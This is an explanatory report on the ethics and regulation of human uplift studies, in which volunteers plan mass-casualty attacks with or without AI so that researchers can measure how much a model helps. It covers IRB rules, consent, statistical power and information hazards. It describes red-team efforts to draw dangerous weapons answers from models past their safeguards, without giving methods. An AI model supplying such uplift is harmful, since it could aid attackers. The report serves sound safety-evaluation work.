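# Ethical and safety constraints on studies that ask people to plan mass-casualty attacks with AI assistance

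## What these studies ask people to do and whom they could harm

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. The method comes largely from medicine, where randomised trials compare patients who get a drug with patients who do not, and teams have used it to study AI in programming, legal work and customer service. In a smaller set of studies, the task concerns mass killing. Participants plan an attack, answer questions that a planner would need answered, or practise laboratory skills of the kind the work requires. Developers and governments use the results to judge how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests.

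The word "uplift" has no settled meaning outside this definition. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer because not every study finds that people do better with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, notes that OpenAI has used the word for one model version's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison.

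### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it a fixed list of questions and grade the answers. Google did a version of this for its Gemini models, with domain experts judging the answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites that test as an example of using people as measuring instruments. The experts assessed what the model could write. Someone who wants to use the answers must still know what to ask, notice mistakes, fit the pieces together and, for most weapons, do skilled physical work. A model that scores well may therefore give a user little help. The scores can also understate the help, since a persistent user corrects the model and asks again.

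In red-team exercises, people play the adversary to find out what an adversary could do. Vaccaro and colleagues object that AI red-teaming usually stops as soon as the model produces harmful text, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with people who had only conventional tools such as web search. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the model added anything.

Governments want the comparison for the same reason. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists uplift studies as a way to learn what a model adds to bad actors' abilities beyond existing tools such as internet search. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must elicit a model's abilities in ways that match what potential misusers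 could do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AI systems already help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was once out of their reach, a claim that only an experiment with non-experts can support.

Developers have a more immediate use for the results, which is to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these thresholds as levels of capability at which a model may need closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Some depend on how much a model helps people. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could have found anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International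 AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

### How a study runs

Before collecting data, the team registers its question, the outcome it will measure and the size of effect that would matter, so that nobody can pick a convenient result afterwards. Such registrations are usually public, but for dangerous topics Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold them in access-controlled repositories. A committee that reviews research on people, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, then examines the plan. Laws on weapons, secrecy and exports may rule out some tasks even if the committee approves them.

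Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals and specialists in the field as stand-ins. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies, point out that the motives, incentives and constraints of stand-ins differ systematically from those of an adversary. Researchers then screen applicants for the right level of skill, as they would in a programming trial, and in a weapons study they may also decide whom they trust with what participants might learn. At this stage, before anyone knows who will get the AI system, they measure each person's subject knowledge and experience with AI, because both affect how much the person can get out of the system.

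A computer then randomly assigns people to an AI group or a control group, which usually has only the internet. This spreads talent and motivation across both groups, so a later difference in scores probably comes from the AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the AI system does the task alone, because an answer that a participant merely copies from the model is evidence of what the model can do and shows very little about how people use it.

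Participants work for a set time while the team logs their activity, keeps the model version fixed and tries to stop the control group from using AI. Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, that control participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other may discuss the task.

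The experts who score the work should not know which group produced it, so the team removes identifying details and shuffles the order. The team also checks that different experts give similar scores. Nobody may test an attack plan, so its score depends on the experts' judgment alone.

The simplest summary of the scores is a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value of 5 means that the AI group did five times as well. If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This flag needs careful interpretation in small studies. If one person out of 20 succeeds with AI and none out of 20 without it, the ratio is infinite, but a single success would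 fall in the AI group half of the time by chance alone. The ratio also does not show the level of performance, since a rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 15 to 75 per cent both give a value of 5.

Ordinary good practice becomes dangerous at the last stage, publication. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to deposit their data, instructions, scoring rubrics and prompts in public repositories. A team that did so after a weapons study would release dangerous material along with experts' marks showing which parts were right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) instead sorts findings into those for the general public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private.

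### A plan, a set of answers or a harmless substitute

What participants submit affects a study's realism, its risks and how it can be scored. A research team can ask for a complete attack plan. This task comes closest to what a planner does, because participants must make every choice themselves and fit the choices together. It also produces the most dangerous document, and every participant has worked through a whole plan. Experts score the plans by judging their feasibility, but a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

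Researchers can avoid having participants write a complete attack plan by asking them separate dangerous questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants ranging from science undergraduates to expert red-teamers worked on varied biology tasks at a computer. The researchers compared novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and AI systems working alone. Answers to set questions are easier to mark consistently than plans. But by choosing the questions, the researcher does part of the attacker's work, and never sees whether the participant could have combined the answers into a plan.

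The remaining option is a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because it needs skills similar to those of the dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes such a trial, in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure at Biosafety Level 2, a moderate level of containment, some with an AI model and some with the internet only. A trial like this can test practical skill as well as knowledge, but how well its results apply to the dangerous task depends on how similar the two tasks are.

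Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure that similarity. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, compute the distance between them, and accept a proxy only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks with, for example, an R² above 0.25 in data not used to fit the prediction. That is a modest bar, since an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. And because nobody may run the weapons task itself, predicting performance on it from the nearest harmless task would still be an extrapolation.

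Uplift figures from these designs measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing them directly and recommends separate measures for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

### Who could be harmed

Participants bear the most direct risk. They may spend days imagining mass murder, handle laboratory materials, or leave with knowledge that makes them a security concern to others. General guidance for AI trials does not cover the last of these risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking harms such as loss of skill, over-reliance on AI and psychological effects, which suit trials of ordinary office tools. The guidelines also suggest that, in fairness, researchers offer the control group access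 to the AI system after the study. If the AI group had used a model without safeguards, offering it to the control group would roughly double the number of people with access to it.

People outside the study face an information hazard, the risk that true information will reach someone who could do harm with it. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, so the information need not look like weapons work. A participant might misuse what they learned or pass it on. A thief or a careless employee might release transcripts, plans or scoring notes. Even a cautious publication carries some risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that a report on such tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI.

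A flawed study can harm the public even if nothing leaks. If a study is too small to detect real uplift, the developer may read the result as evidence of safety and release the model with weak safeguards. An attacker could then get help that a better study would have revealed. Researchers therefore have an ethical duty to run the study well, alongside their duties to protect participants and guard information. If a committee makes a study safer but uninformative, people are exposed to the remaining risks for no benefit. False alarms also do harm, because needless restrictions block legitimate science, but Vaccaro and colleagues judge that missing a danger is worse when the threat is catastrophic, and that seems right.

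### Validity and statistical power

Construct validity is the degree to which a study measures what it claims to measure. A written driving test, for example, is a poor measure of driving skill because people can pass it without being able to park. A study of AI-assisted attack plans would have the same problem if its expert graders rewarded fluent prose, since AI systems write fluently regardless of the quality of the content.

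Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between groups can be attributed to the AI system rather than to something else. In an uplift study, control participants who secretly use AI may weaken it, as may a developer who updates the model halfway through.

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people and settings, in this case real attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still lack expertise and practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to act on that information, and from insiders, who can bypass the usual checks. We can learn little about groups or insiders from a trial of students working alone.

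Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Ten tosses are almost never enough to show that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a thousand almost always are. Small uplift studies have the same problem. With 30 people in each group and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a study has about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

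Researchers disagree about how much statistical power to require. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95 per cent power, at the usual significance threshold, to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. When a study finds no significant difference, they also want a test of whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false positives, which can set bad precedents in a young field, and sets the threshold for novel claims at 0.005. In the example above, that cuts the chance of detection from one in three to about one in ten unless the team recruits more people. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI speeds up office work, but in a study meant to detect a catastrophic danger, missing a real effect is the worse error.

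*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the pursuit of statistical power altogether. After trying out their protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that studies should instead aim to describe in rich detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators do not currently need a single yes or no. That premise is hard to reconcile with the safeguard decisions of 2025. Description can explain why people succeeded or failed, but a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large an effect the study could have missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more usefully calls for researchers running small studies to state plainly what their sample had the power to show.

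### How protection changes the result

Most measures that reduce harm also make a study less like a real attack. This can lead researchers to either underestimate or overestimate the danger, so they have to work out the direction of the error case by case.

Leaving a model's safeguards on protects participants and the public, but it understates what an attacker could get from a model without them. Splitting a plan into separate questions misses AI's main contribution if AI helps mainly with joining the steps. If most attackers fail at joining the steps, good answers to the separate questions exaggerate the threat. Using a harmless proxy task can also skew the measured uplift. Instructions for harmless work may be easy to find online, which improves the control group's results and reduces the uplift, but a model may also answer freely where it would have refused a dangerous request, which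 increases the uplift.

Careful screening tends to select stable, well-educated people, who are probably less driven than committed attackers and more skilled than many of them. Their skill leaves less room for AI to improve their performance, but it also helps them use the AI system better. Short sessions limit what participants learn about weapons, but they also favour whoever works faster, probably the AI group. An attacker with months to spare might do as well with ordinary search.

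Occasionally a safety measure also improves the experiment. Paskov and colleagues list restricted laptops and blocked websites among the ways to keep control participants from using AI tools, and the same restrictions can stop dangerous notes from leaving the room. They still make the study somewhat less realistic, because an attacker would work at home with whatever tools he liked.

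## What ethics review boards examine and what they leave out

In the United States, a set of federal regulations called the Common Rule determines which studies an institutional review board (IRB) must review and what it must check. Its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a national commission set out three duties towards research participants: respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and securing benefit) and justice. According to IFP, a think tank, 15 federal agencies adopted the rule in 1991. Sixteen departments and agencies issued the current version, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register. They include the departments of Defense, Energy (which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories) and Commerce (which houses the government's centre for testing AI models). The citation 45 CFR 46 refers to the Department of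 Health and Human Services (HHS) copy of the rule.

The Common Rule is meant to protect the people who take part in research. In an attack-planning study, much of the danger falls on people outside the study, and the rule gives an IRB little basis for assessing that danger.

### Which studies the rule covers

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A randomised uplift trial meant for publication clearly qualifies. A company's test of one unreleased model, run only to decide whether to launch it, is harder to classify. The company could call it product testing, since it wants an answer about its own product. But many such tests also aim to find out what AI does for novices in general, and keeping the result secret doesn't change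 that aim. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, who did not expect to publish three of the studies for proprietary or security reasons. Seven of the 16 concerned worst-case misuse.

A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, so giving one group an AI system and withholding it from the other makes participants in both groups human subjects.

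Even then, the rule applies only if a federal agency that has adopted it conducts, supports or regulates the research. It normally doesn't cover a developer that pays for its own study and has no federal grant or partner. The developer may still use an IRB voluntarily, as in the study that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific ran with OpenAI. University partners and journals often insist on review, and it gives a company evidence that it took care if something later goes wrong. But a company that volunteers for review can decide how much of its work to submit.

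When institutions with federal funding fill in the form promising to follow the Common Rule, they can choose to tick a box that extends it to studies without federal money. The Health Care Compliance Association's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) reports that the federal Office for Human Research Protections announced in June 2025 that it planned to remove the box. By January 2026 the office, which had lost staff including its director, had not followed up.

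State law can extend federal protections to privately funded research, and the Common Rule does not override state laws that give participants additional protection. A 2002 Maryland statute requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the work. A privately funded uplift trial with volunteers in Baltimore would therefore need IRB review unless an exemption applied, while the same trial in another state might not.

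The United Kingdom has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. The law requires an ethics committee's approval for some health research, such as clinical trials of medicines. For most other research, the requirement comes from universities and public funders. The Ministry of Defence has its own ethics committee for research on people. A company that pays for its own desk-based study of attack planning may be about as free from required ethics review in the United Kingdom as in the United States.

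### What a board must find before it approves a study

An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. When the full board reviews a study, it needs approval from a majority of the members present. Section 46.111 lists what they must establish before approving the study.

| Requirement in section 46.111(a) | What it could mean in an attack-planning study |
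|---|---|
| The design is sound and keeps risks to subjects as low as possible | Shorter sessions, support for people whom the task distresses, and no laboratory work where a written task would do |
| Risks to subjects are reasonable given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge | Participants gain almost nothing themselves, so the case rests on the value of the knowledge |
| The selection of subjects is equitable | Security screening needs a reason tied to the study's purpose |
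| Subjects give informed consent, and the team documents it | A signed form may link a name to an attack plan |
| Where appropriate, the team monitors the data for the subjects' safety | Staff watch transcripts for signs of distress |
| Where appropriate, the team protects privacy and keeps data confidential | Coded names, restricted access and secure storage |

Nearly everything ethics review boards examine concerns the participants. Some measures that protect participants also protect the public, but only incidentally. Secure storage, for instance, keeps participants' names private and also keeps their attack plans from being stolen. Once the team removes the names, the plans pose little risk to participants' privacy, but they are just as useful to a thief.

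The requirement of sound design lets a board object to low statistical power without going beyond its duty to participants, because a study too small to detect a worrying effect exposes them to risk for very little knowledge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* could help boards assess design, since it is meant partly as a checklist for reviewers. Its five principles cover four kinds of validity, plus transparency and repeatability. A reviewer who worked through them would learn whether a study could support its conclusion, but not whether its materials were safe to hand out.

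Two other provisions extend a little beyond the participants. An IRB must be able to judge whether research is acceptable under applicable law, which would include laws on weapons and exports. Institutions must also have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". The theft of attack plans could well be such a problem, so an institution may have to report a danger to the public after the event that section 46.111 did not require its IRB to weigh beforehand.

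### The clause on long-range effects

Section 46.111(a)(2) also limits what a board may count as a risk. When weighing risks against benefits, the board should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's only example is the effect of research on public policy.

A review board weighs the importance of the knowledge a study may produce as a benefit, but it should not count possible misuse of that knowledge as a risk. In an uplift study, the board could credit a finding that might lead a developer to strengthen its model's safeguards. It should ignore the possibility that the same finding shows an attacker which model to use.

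Ethicists disagree about how far the clause extends. In *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the Office for Human Research Protections records a workshop it held on the subject. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, said there that some people think the clause excludes all risks to third parties, while others think it only separates IRB review from policy analysis. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher, read it as an instruction not to consider how anyone might misuse the results.

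The narrower reading, on which the clause only keeps boards out of policy analysis, fits the wording better. The clause covers long-range effects of applying knowledge, but research can also hurt outsiders in other ways, and a leak within a week of the study is hardly a long-range effect. Even if the clause permits a board to consider outsiders, a board that ignored them would still comply with the rule, because the criterion containing the clause weighs only risks to subjects. The workshop's organisers also stated that no regulation requires protection for third parties.

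Jonathan Kimmelman, another ethicist at the workshop, defined bystander risk as harm that follows directly from the research activities, rather than from the knowledge they generate and its application. His definition would exclude harm from a published finding that helps attackers choose a model, and harm from a developer's decision to release a dangerous model after a study has missed the danger.

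The risk of stolen transcripts is harder to classify. Transcripts contain knowledge, but the knowledge gained in an uplift study is normally the difference between two groups' scores, and the participants' plans are the raw material for measuring it. Theft of the plans looks more like a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, because the research created the hazard and it reached the public without anyone applying the study's conclusion. On that view, a board may consider the risk of theft.

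Holly Fernandez Lynch, a specialist in research ethics and law, argued at the workshop that researchers must anticipate and plan for volunteers who leave an infection trial while still contagious. A participant who leaves a study with dangerous knowledge poses a similar risk, except that the participant would have to choose to commit a crime, whereas a contagious person can hurt others by accident. Shah raised the legal idea of an intervening cause, meaning a person who acts between the original conduct and the harm. A criminal's choice may lessen the researchers' blame, but they can still foresee it, which is the reason to screen participants.

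Another objection is that the victims cannot be identified in advance. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), argued that reviewers should consider only identifiable third parties, because considering unknown groups starts to resemble making public policy. His limit would exclude almost every victim of a future mass-casualty attack. Shah rejected the limit for risks that arise from subjects' behaviour, and Donn Colby, a physician who works on HIV trials, agreed with her. The workshop did not settle whether the limit should apply to weapons research, because its organisers had excluded risks that arise from the knowledge a study produces.

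If a board does count the public, it needs a standard for how much risk is too much. In 2017 the NIH asked a working group whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus. The group thought the risk to the volunteers justifiable with their consent, but wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero. Too little was known about transmission to promise that, so the group advised the NIH not to go ahead at that time. Fernandez Lynch considered near zero too strict. For outsiders who have not consented, she proposed the same limit that the Common Rule sets for studies that enrol subjects under a waiver of consent. Such studies may pose no more than minimal risk, which means harm no more likely or severe than people ordinarily meet in daily life. She also set out the standard of negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on others without their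 consent.

The minimal-risk standard is hard to apply to studies of mass-casualty weapons, because the probability that one study contributes to an attack may be much lower than for everyday risks, but the harm would be much greater. A reasonableness standard suits these studies better, because under it a board also asks whether a less dangerous design would answer the same question. The Zika group doubted the trial's social value partly because the vaccine's sponsors did not plan to wait for the results. Likewise, a developer that will release its model before an uplift study ends cannot claim a safer release as the study's benefit.

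### Two ways out of full review

The rule exempts some research on "benign behavioral interventions" from ordinary IRB review. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance, and researchers may collect data only from subjects' spoken or written responses or from recordings of the subjects. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not invasive, with no lasting ill effects, and researchers must have no reason to expect that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving a puzzle.

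A federal advisory committee explained in recommendations published by HHS (2017) that "brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. If the team cannot separate the intervention from the data collection, as in most uplift studies, the whole activity must fit within that limit. The committee accepted the ordinary stress of a timed task, but not a simulated dating app in which students face a staged rejection, because it could humiliate them. It also ruled out data from any device worn on the body.

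A study in which people spend several days on a complete attack plan is therefore too long to pass, and a laboratory trial fails because its work is physical. But a study that gives volunteers two hours of dangerous biology questions might pass if they know beforehand what the questions are about and do not mind. A cautious board would hesitate over two hours of imagining a massacre, because whether that is harmless depends on the person and the task. Answering technical questions without a story about victims is closer to the timed tests that the committee accepted.

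The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions. The team can record answers so that nobody can readily link them to participants, which is difficult if it has screened people and kept a key to their names. It can show that disclosing the answers would not expose participants to criminal liability or damage their reputation or employment, which is hard to argue when the answers are instructions for a weapon. Otherwise, the study needs a limited IRB review, which covers only whether the privacy and confidentiality protections are adequate. A short but dangerous study could therefore go ahead after a board had reviewed only those protections. The exemption depends on what the intervention does to participants, not on how useful their answers would be to someone else.

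The other way to avoid review is open mainly to governments. Section 46.102(l) excludes from the definition of research certain "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions. Each agency determines which activities qualify. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, a university guide to the regulations, describes the excluded activities as government-related. A company cannot exclude its own study by calling it a matter of national security, though an agency might exclude work that a contractor does on its behalf.

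The word "operational" should limit the exclusion. An agency is carrying out a mission when its own analysts use an AI system to find weaknesses in a particular facility's defences. But recruiting 100 students and randomising them to learn how much AI helps novices is research in the ordinary sense, even if the result later serves a mission. National security agencies are not exempt from the rule as a whole, and HHS lists the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency among the bodies that apply it. Still, the agency that wants the study also decides whether the exclusion applies, and outsiders have little chance to challenge that decision if the study is classified.

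### When staff play the attackers

Developers and research institutes often use their own employees in red-team exercises. Whether those employees are researchers or subjects depends on the phrase "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. If a specialist tries to draw dangerous answers from a model and the team studies only the model's output, the information is about the model, and the specialist is a researcher. If the team scores the specialist's plan, compares it with a colleague's plan written without AI, and reports how much better people did with AI, the information is about the people, so they are subjects regardless of their job titles.

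Daniel Nelson, a former director of the Environmental Protection Agency's human research office, described similar borderline cases at the OHRP workshop. In one, a professor interviews IRB directors about their boards' workload and policies, and the directors may only be passing on information about an institution. In another, members of the public help to study lead in their neighbours' homes, and Nelson asked whether they were subjects, extensions of the research team or some of both. An employee who helps to design an attack-planning task and then attempts it has the same mixed role.

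Whether participants are classified as research subjects or staff affects their protections. Subjects can expect independent review, a consent process and the freedom to stop. Staff have an employment contract and whatever workplace protections come with it, and may find it awkward to tell a manager that the work has become too distressing after a month of planning murders. The psychological risks are much the same in both roles, but an employer can vet its staff thoroughly and bind them to secrecy for years, which better protects the public.

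Using employees as participants also affects the evidence. Those who know the study's purpose may work harder in the condition they expect to succeed, and employees resemble a novice attacker even less than students do. A team that avoids IRB review by treating its staff as instruments rather than subjects should not present their scores as a measurement of how much AI helps people. If the team's report compares people's performance, it is safer to treat them as subjects and have someone other than their manager recruit them.

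### Bringing security expertise into the review

An IRB may invite specialists to help with matters beyond its members' competence, but the specialists cannot vote. A weapons expert could warn the board that a harmless-looking list of questions would save an attacker months. The members would still have to decide under criteria written to protect research subjects, and making the expert a full member would not change those criteria.

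Kimmelman's proposal deals with this by giving IRBs a narrow, definite task, though he regards them as the only established mechanism able to oversee third-party risk. A board would ask whether the study puts bystanders at risk and whether legitimate and effective arrangements exist to manage that risk. If they do not, it would assess the researchers' plan and have them revise it. For attack-planning studies, this would let an IRB insist on a security review without conducting it.

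A separate panel could do the review, as one did for the Zika trial. This would not require a change in the law, because section 46.112 lets an institution's officials refuse a study that its IRB has approved. They can therefore make their own approval depend on a second review for information hazards. Institutions may also rely on another organisation's IRB if they document who is responsible for what, so several developers and universities could share one board with vetted members instead of each finding its own specialists. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also proposed information security frameworks, mainly to help document and interpret results. Such frameworks would be more useful if they also governed the tasks before anyone saw them.

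Objections about workload come from the people who would do the reviews. Ben Mooso, an IRB specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on a December 2025 webcast that boards face a growing workload and "mission creep", and that institutions often make IRB offices handle every kind of research compliance. The webcast introduced NACHRP, an independent committee made up mostly of former members of the federal advisory committee that HHS dissolved in 2025. The Health Care Compliance Association reports that NACHRP's first project would lighten review by letting an IRB's administrative office approve minimal-risk studies outside the Common Rule without fitting them into the federal categories.

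NACHRP's members still want riskier research to go to a full board. But Eric Mah, who presented the review process, starts from the risk a study poses to its participants. A two-hour session of weapons questions, paid for by a developer, might be minimal-risk in that sense and get the lightest review available. An institution that adopts such a scheme could avoid this by requiring a security review for any study involving weapons knowledge, even if the risk to participants is low.

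Delay is a particular problem in this field because the AI systems change. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer obtain the earlier version. A review lasting several months could leave researchers planning to test a system that no longer exists, or reporting on a model that the public has already been using for months. If the developer keeps a fixed version available, the researchers can at least finish the planned study, though the result may still come too late to inform a decision about release.

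Secrecy is harder to reconcile with how an IRB works. The non-scientist and the member from outside the institution are there to bring an independent view, and they cannot judge a task they have not seen. But each additional person who reads the task could also leak it. One compromise would be to give the IRB the consent form, the schedule, the support arrangements and a harmless sample task, while a small vetted panel reads the real tasks. The two groups would then have to tell each other what they decide. If the panel split an attack plan into separate questions to reduce the hazard, the IRB would need to know, because the study might no longer be able to answer the question participants were taking the risk for.

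## Informed consent and the risks participants take

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) normally requires researchers to obtain informed consent before they involve anyone in a study. They must use language the person understands, allow enough time for a decision, and give the information a reasonable person would want. The consent form must open with a short summary of the main reasons for and against taking part. It may not waive participants' legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

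The section also lists nine basic elements of consent, some of which need adapting for a study in which people plan an attack.

| Element | What the team would have to explain |
|---|---|
| Purpose, duration and procedures | That participants will plan a fictional mass killing, with or without AI, and how long it will take |
| Foreseeable risks and discomforts | Distress, suspicion from others, and the burden of keeping what they learn secret |
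| Benefits to participants or others | That participants gain little, and that the public gains only if someone acts on the results |
| Alternatives that might be better for the participant | Usually nothing, though students who take part for course credit need another way to earn it |
| Confidentiality of records | Who may read the plans and logs, including graders, the developer and possibly the government |
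| Compensation and treatment for injury, if the risk is more than minimal | Whether the team pays for counselling, and for how long |
| Contacts for questions, rights and injuries | How to reach someone outside the team who has permission to hear the details |
| Freedom to refuse or stop without penalty | That leaving ends the work but not the duty of secrecy |
| Future use of identifiable information | Whether the developer may reuse conversations once the team has removed the names |

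Informed consent includes further elements where appropriate. For an attack-planning study, the team should warn participants that some risks are unforeseeable, explain when it may remove them from the study without their consent, and promise to tell them about new findings that might make them reconsider taking part. A leak of plans from an earlier session would arguably be such a finding.

### What recruits can learn before screening

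A team wants to keep dangerous material away from people it has not vetted, but recruits cannot agree to a task they know nothing about. The rule lets the team vet applicants first, then explain the task and ask for consent. An IRB can allow researchers to question applicants or look up their records before obtaining informed consent, if the purpose is to decide who is eligible. Other laws may still require an applicant's permission for a background check.

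Even the first advertisement can state that the study involves planning a fictional mass-casualty attack and requires vetting and secrecy, as well as how long it takes and what it pays. None of this would help an attacker. People who pass the vetting could then learn the type of weapon and read the full consent form, but would see the task itself only on the day.

Recruits would learn more from a sample of the work than from a warning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The team sent out a completed sample plan beforehand to show the expected level of detail. But a completed attack plan is itself hazardous. A plan in the same format for something harmless, such as moving a museum's collection,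 would show people the workload, though not how the real subject might make them feel.

Researchers may worry that frank warnings will deter participants. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowdworkers who handle harmful content for AI companies, workers wanted clarity and control over what they would see, while the people who design their tasks feared that detailed warnings would discourage people from joining or harm the data. *Locating Risk* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 task designers, notes the lack of standard workflows for warnings and consent. In an attack-planning study, a blunt warning will also change who applies. It may put off squeamish people and attract the morbidly curious. The team can't avoid this effect without misleading applicants, but it can report how many people dropped out after each stage of disclosure.

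### Leaving the study

Participants may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. In most research, stopping returns them roughly to where they started, but someone who leaves after a day of planning an attack still knows what they read. The right to withdraw therefore protects them less than it would in other studies, and it hardly protects the public.

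It is best to let participants decide whether to continue before they see dangerous material. If the team introduces the material in steps and pauses before each one, a participant can leave having seen only what they agreed to see. It is also safer to pay participants in full regardless of when they leave, because the prospect of losing the second day's fee gives them a reason to stay.

People who withdraw may also want the team to destroy their work. The team can delete a half-finished plan, but it may need to keep a security record of which materials the person saw. The Common Rule requires institutions to keep their review boards' records, including reports of injuries, for at least three years after a study ends. Those records do not include participants' plans, so the rule doesn't stop a team from destroying the plans sooner.

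Withdrawals can also distort the result. If the task upsets people in the AI group more than those in the other group, and the most upset leave, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The team should therefore use the consent form to ask participants whether it may use their partial work if they withdraw, and should report withdrawals by group.

### Secrecy, complaints and therapy

A non-disclosure agreement can reasonably cover technical details, but it becomes harmful if participants think it forbids them to say that the study upset them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), which argues for better mental health support for red-teamers, notes that such agreements typically cover the vulnerabilities people find but may not cover their emotional experience. It suggests that red-teamers from different companies could meet to talk about how the work felt.

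The confidentiality agreement should list the people a participant may always talk to, including a therapist, a doctor, a lawyer, the IRB and the police, because someone who cannot sleep and is afraid of a lawsuit needs a clear answer. A therapist rarely needs to know how a weapon works, so the participant can say that they spent two days imagining a massacre and leave out the technical details.

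Talking to a therapist about the study could cause trouble for a participant, because in many US states therapists may have a duty to act if a patient seems to threaten others. A letter from the institution confirming that the person took part in a study would help, as would access to a vetted counsellor who already knows about the research.

A participant who wants to complain that a task was too dangerous may be unable to explain why without describing its technical content. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers running human uplift studies to consult an expert advisory board as well as an IRB. A vetted board member with no stake in the results could hear such complaints.

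### Distress and the evidence from red-teamers

The closest evidence about distress comes from people who red-team AI systems. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities to spend 45 minutes provoking chatbots into insulting people like them. Distress, rated from 0 to 100, rose by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount, while positive emotions and individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

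Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or hopelessness about their future. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. Nobody reported sustained distress afterwards, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Most participants were still keen to continue, and 14 thought that 45 minutes was too short.

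Part of this distress was specific to the task. Unlike people planning an attack on fictional strangers, the participants were the targets of the insults they were eliciting, and the researchers had chosen people who had already suffered from the stereotype. However, Kim and colleagues excluded applicants with signs of trauma, offered a guided breathing exercise, and had researchers trained in counselling psychology watch for distress. A study without those precautions might upset people more. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group doing a dull task for 45 minutes, so some of the increase may reflect fatigue or frustration.

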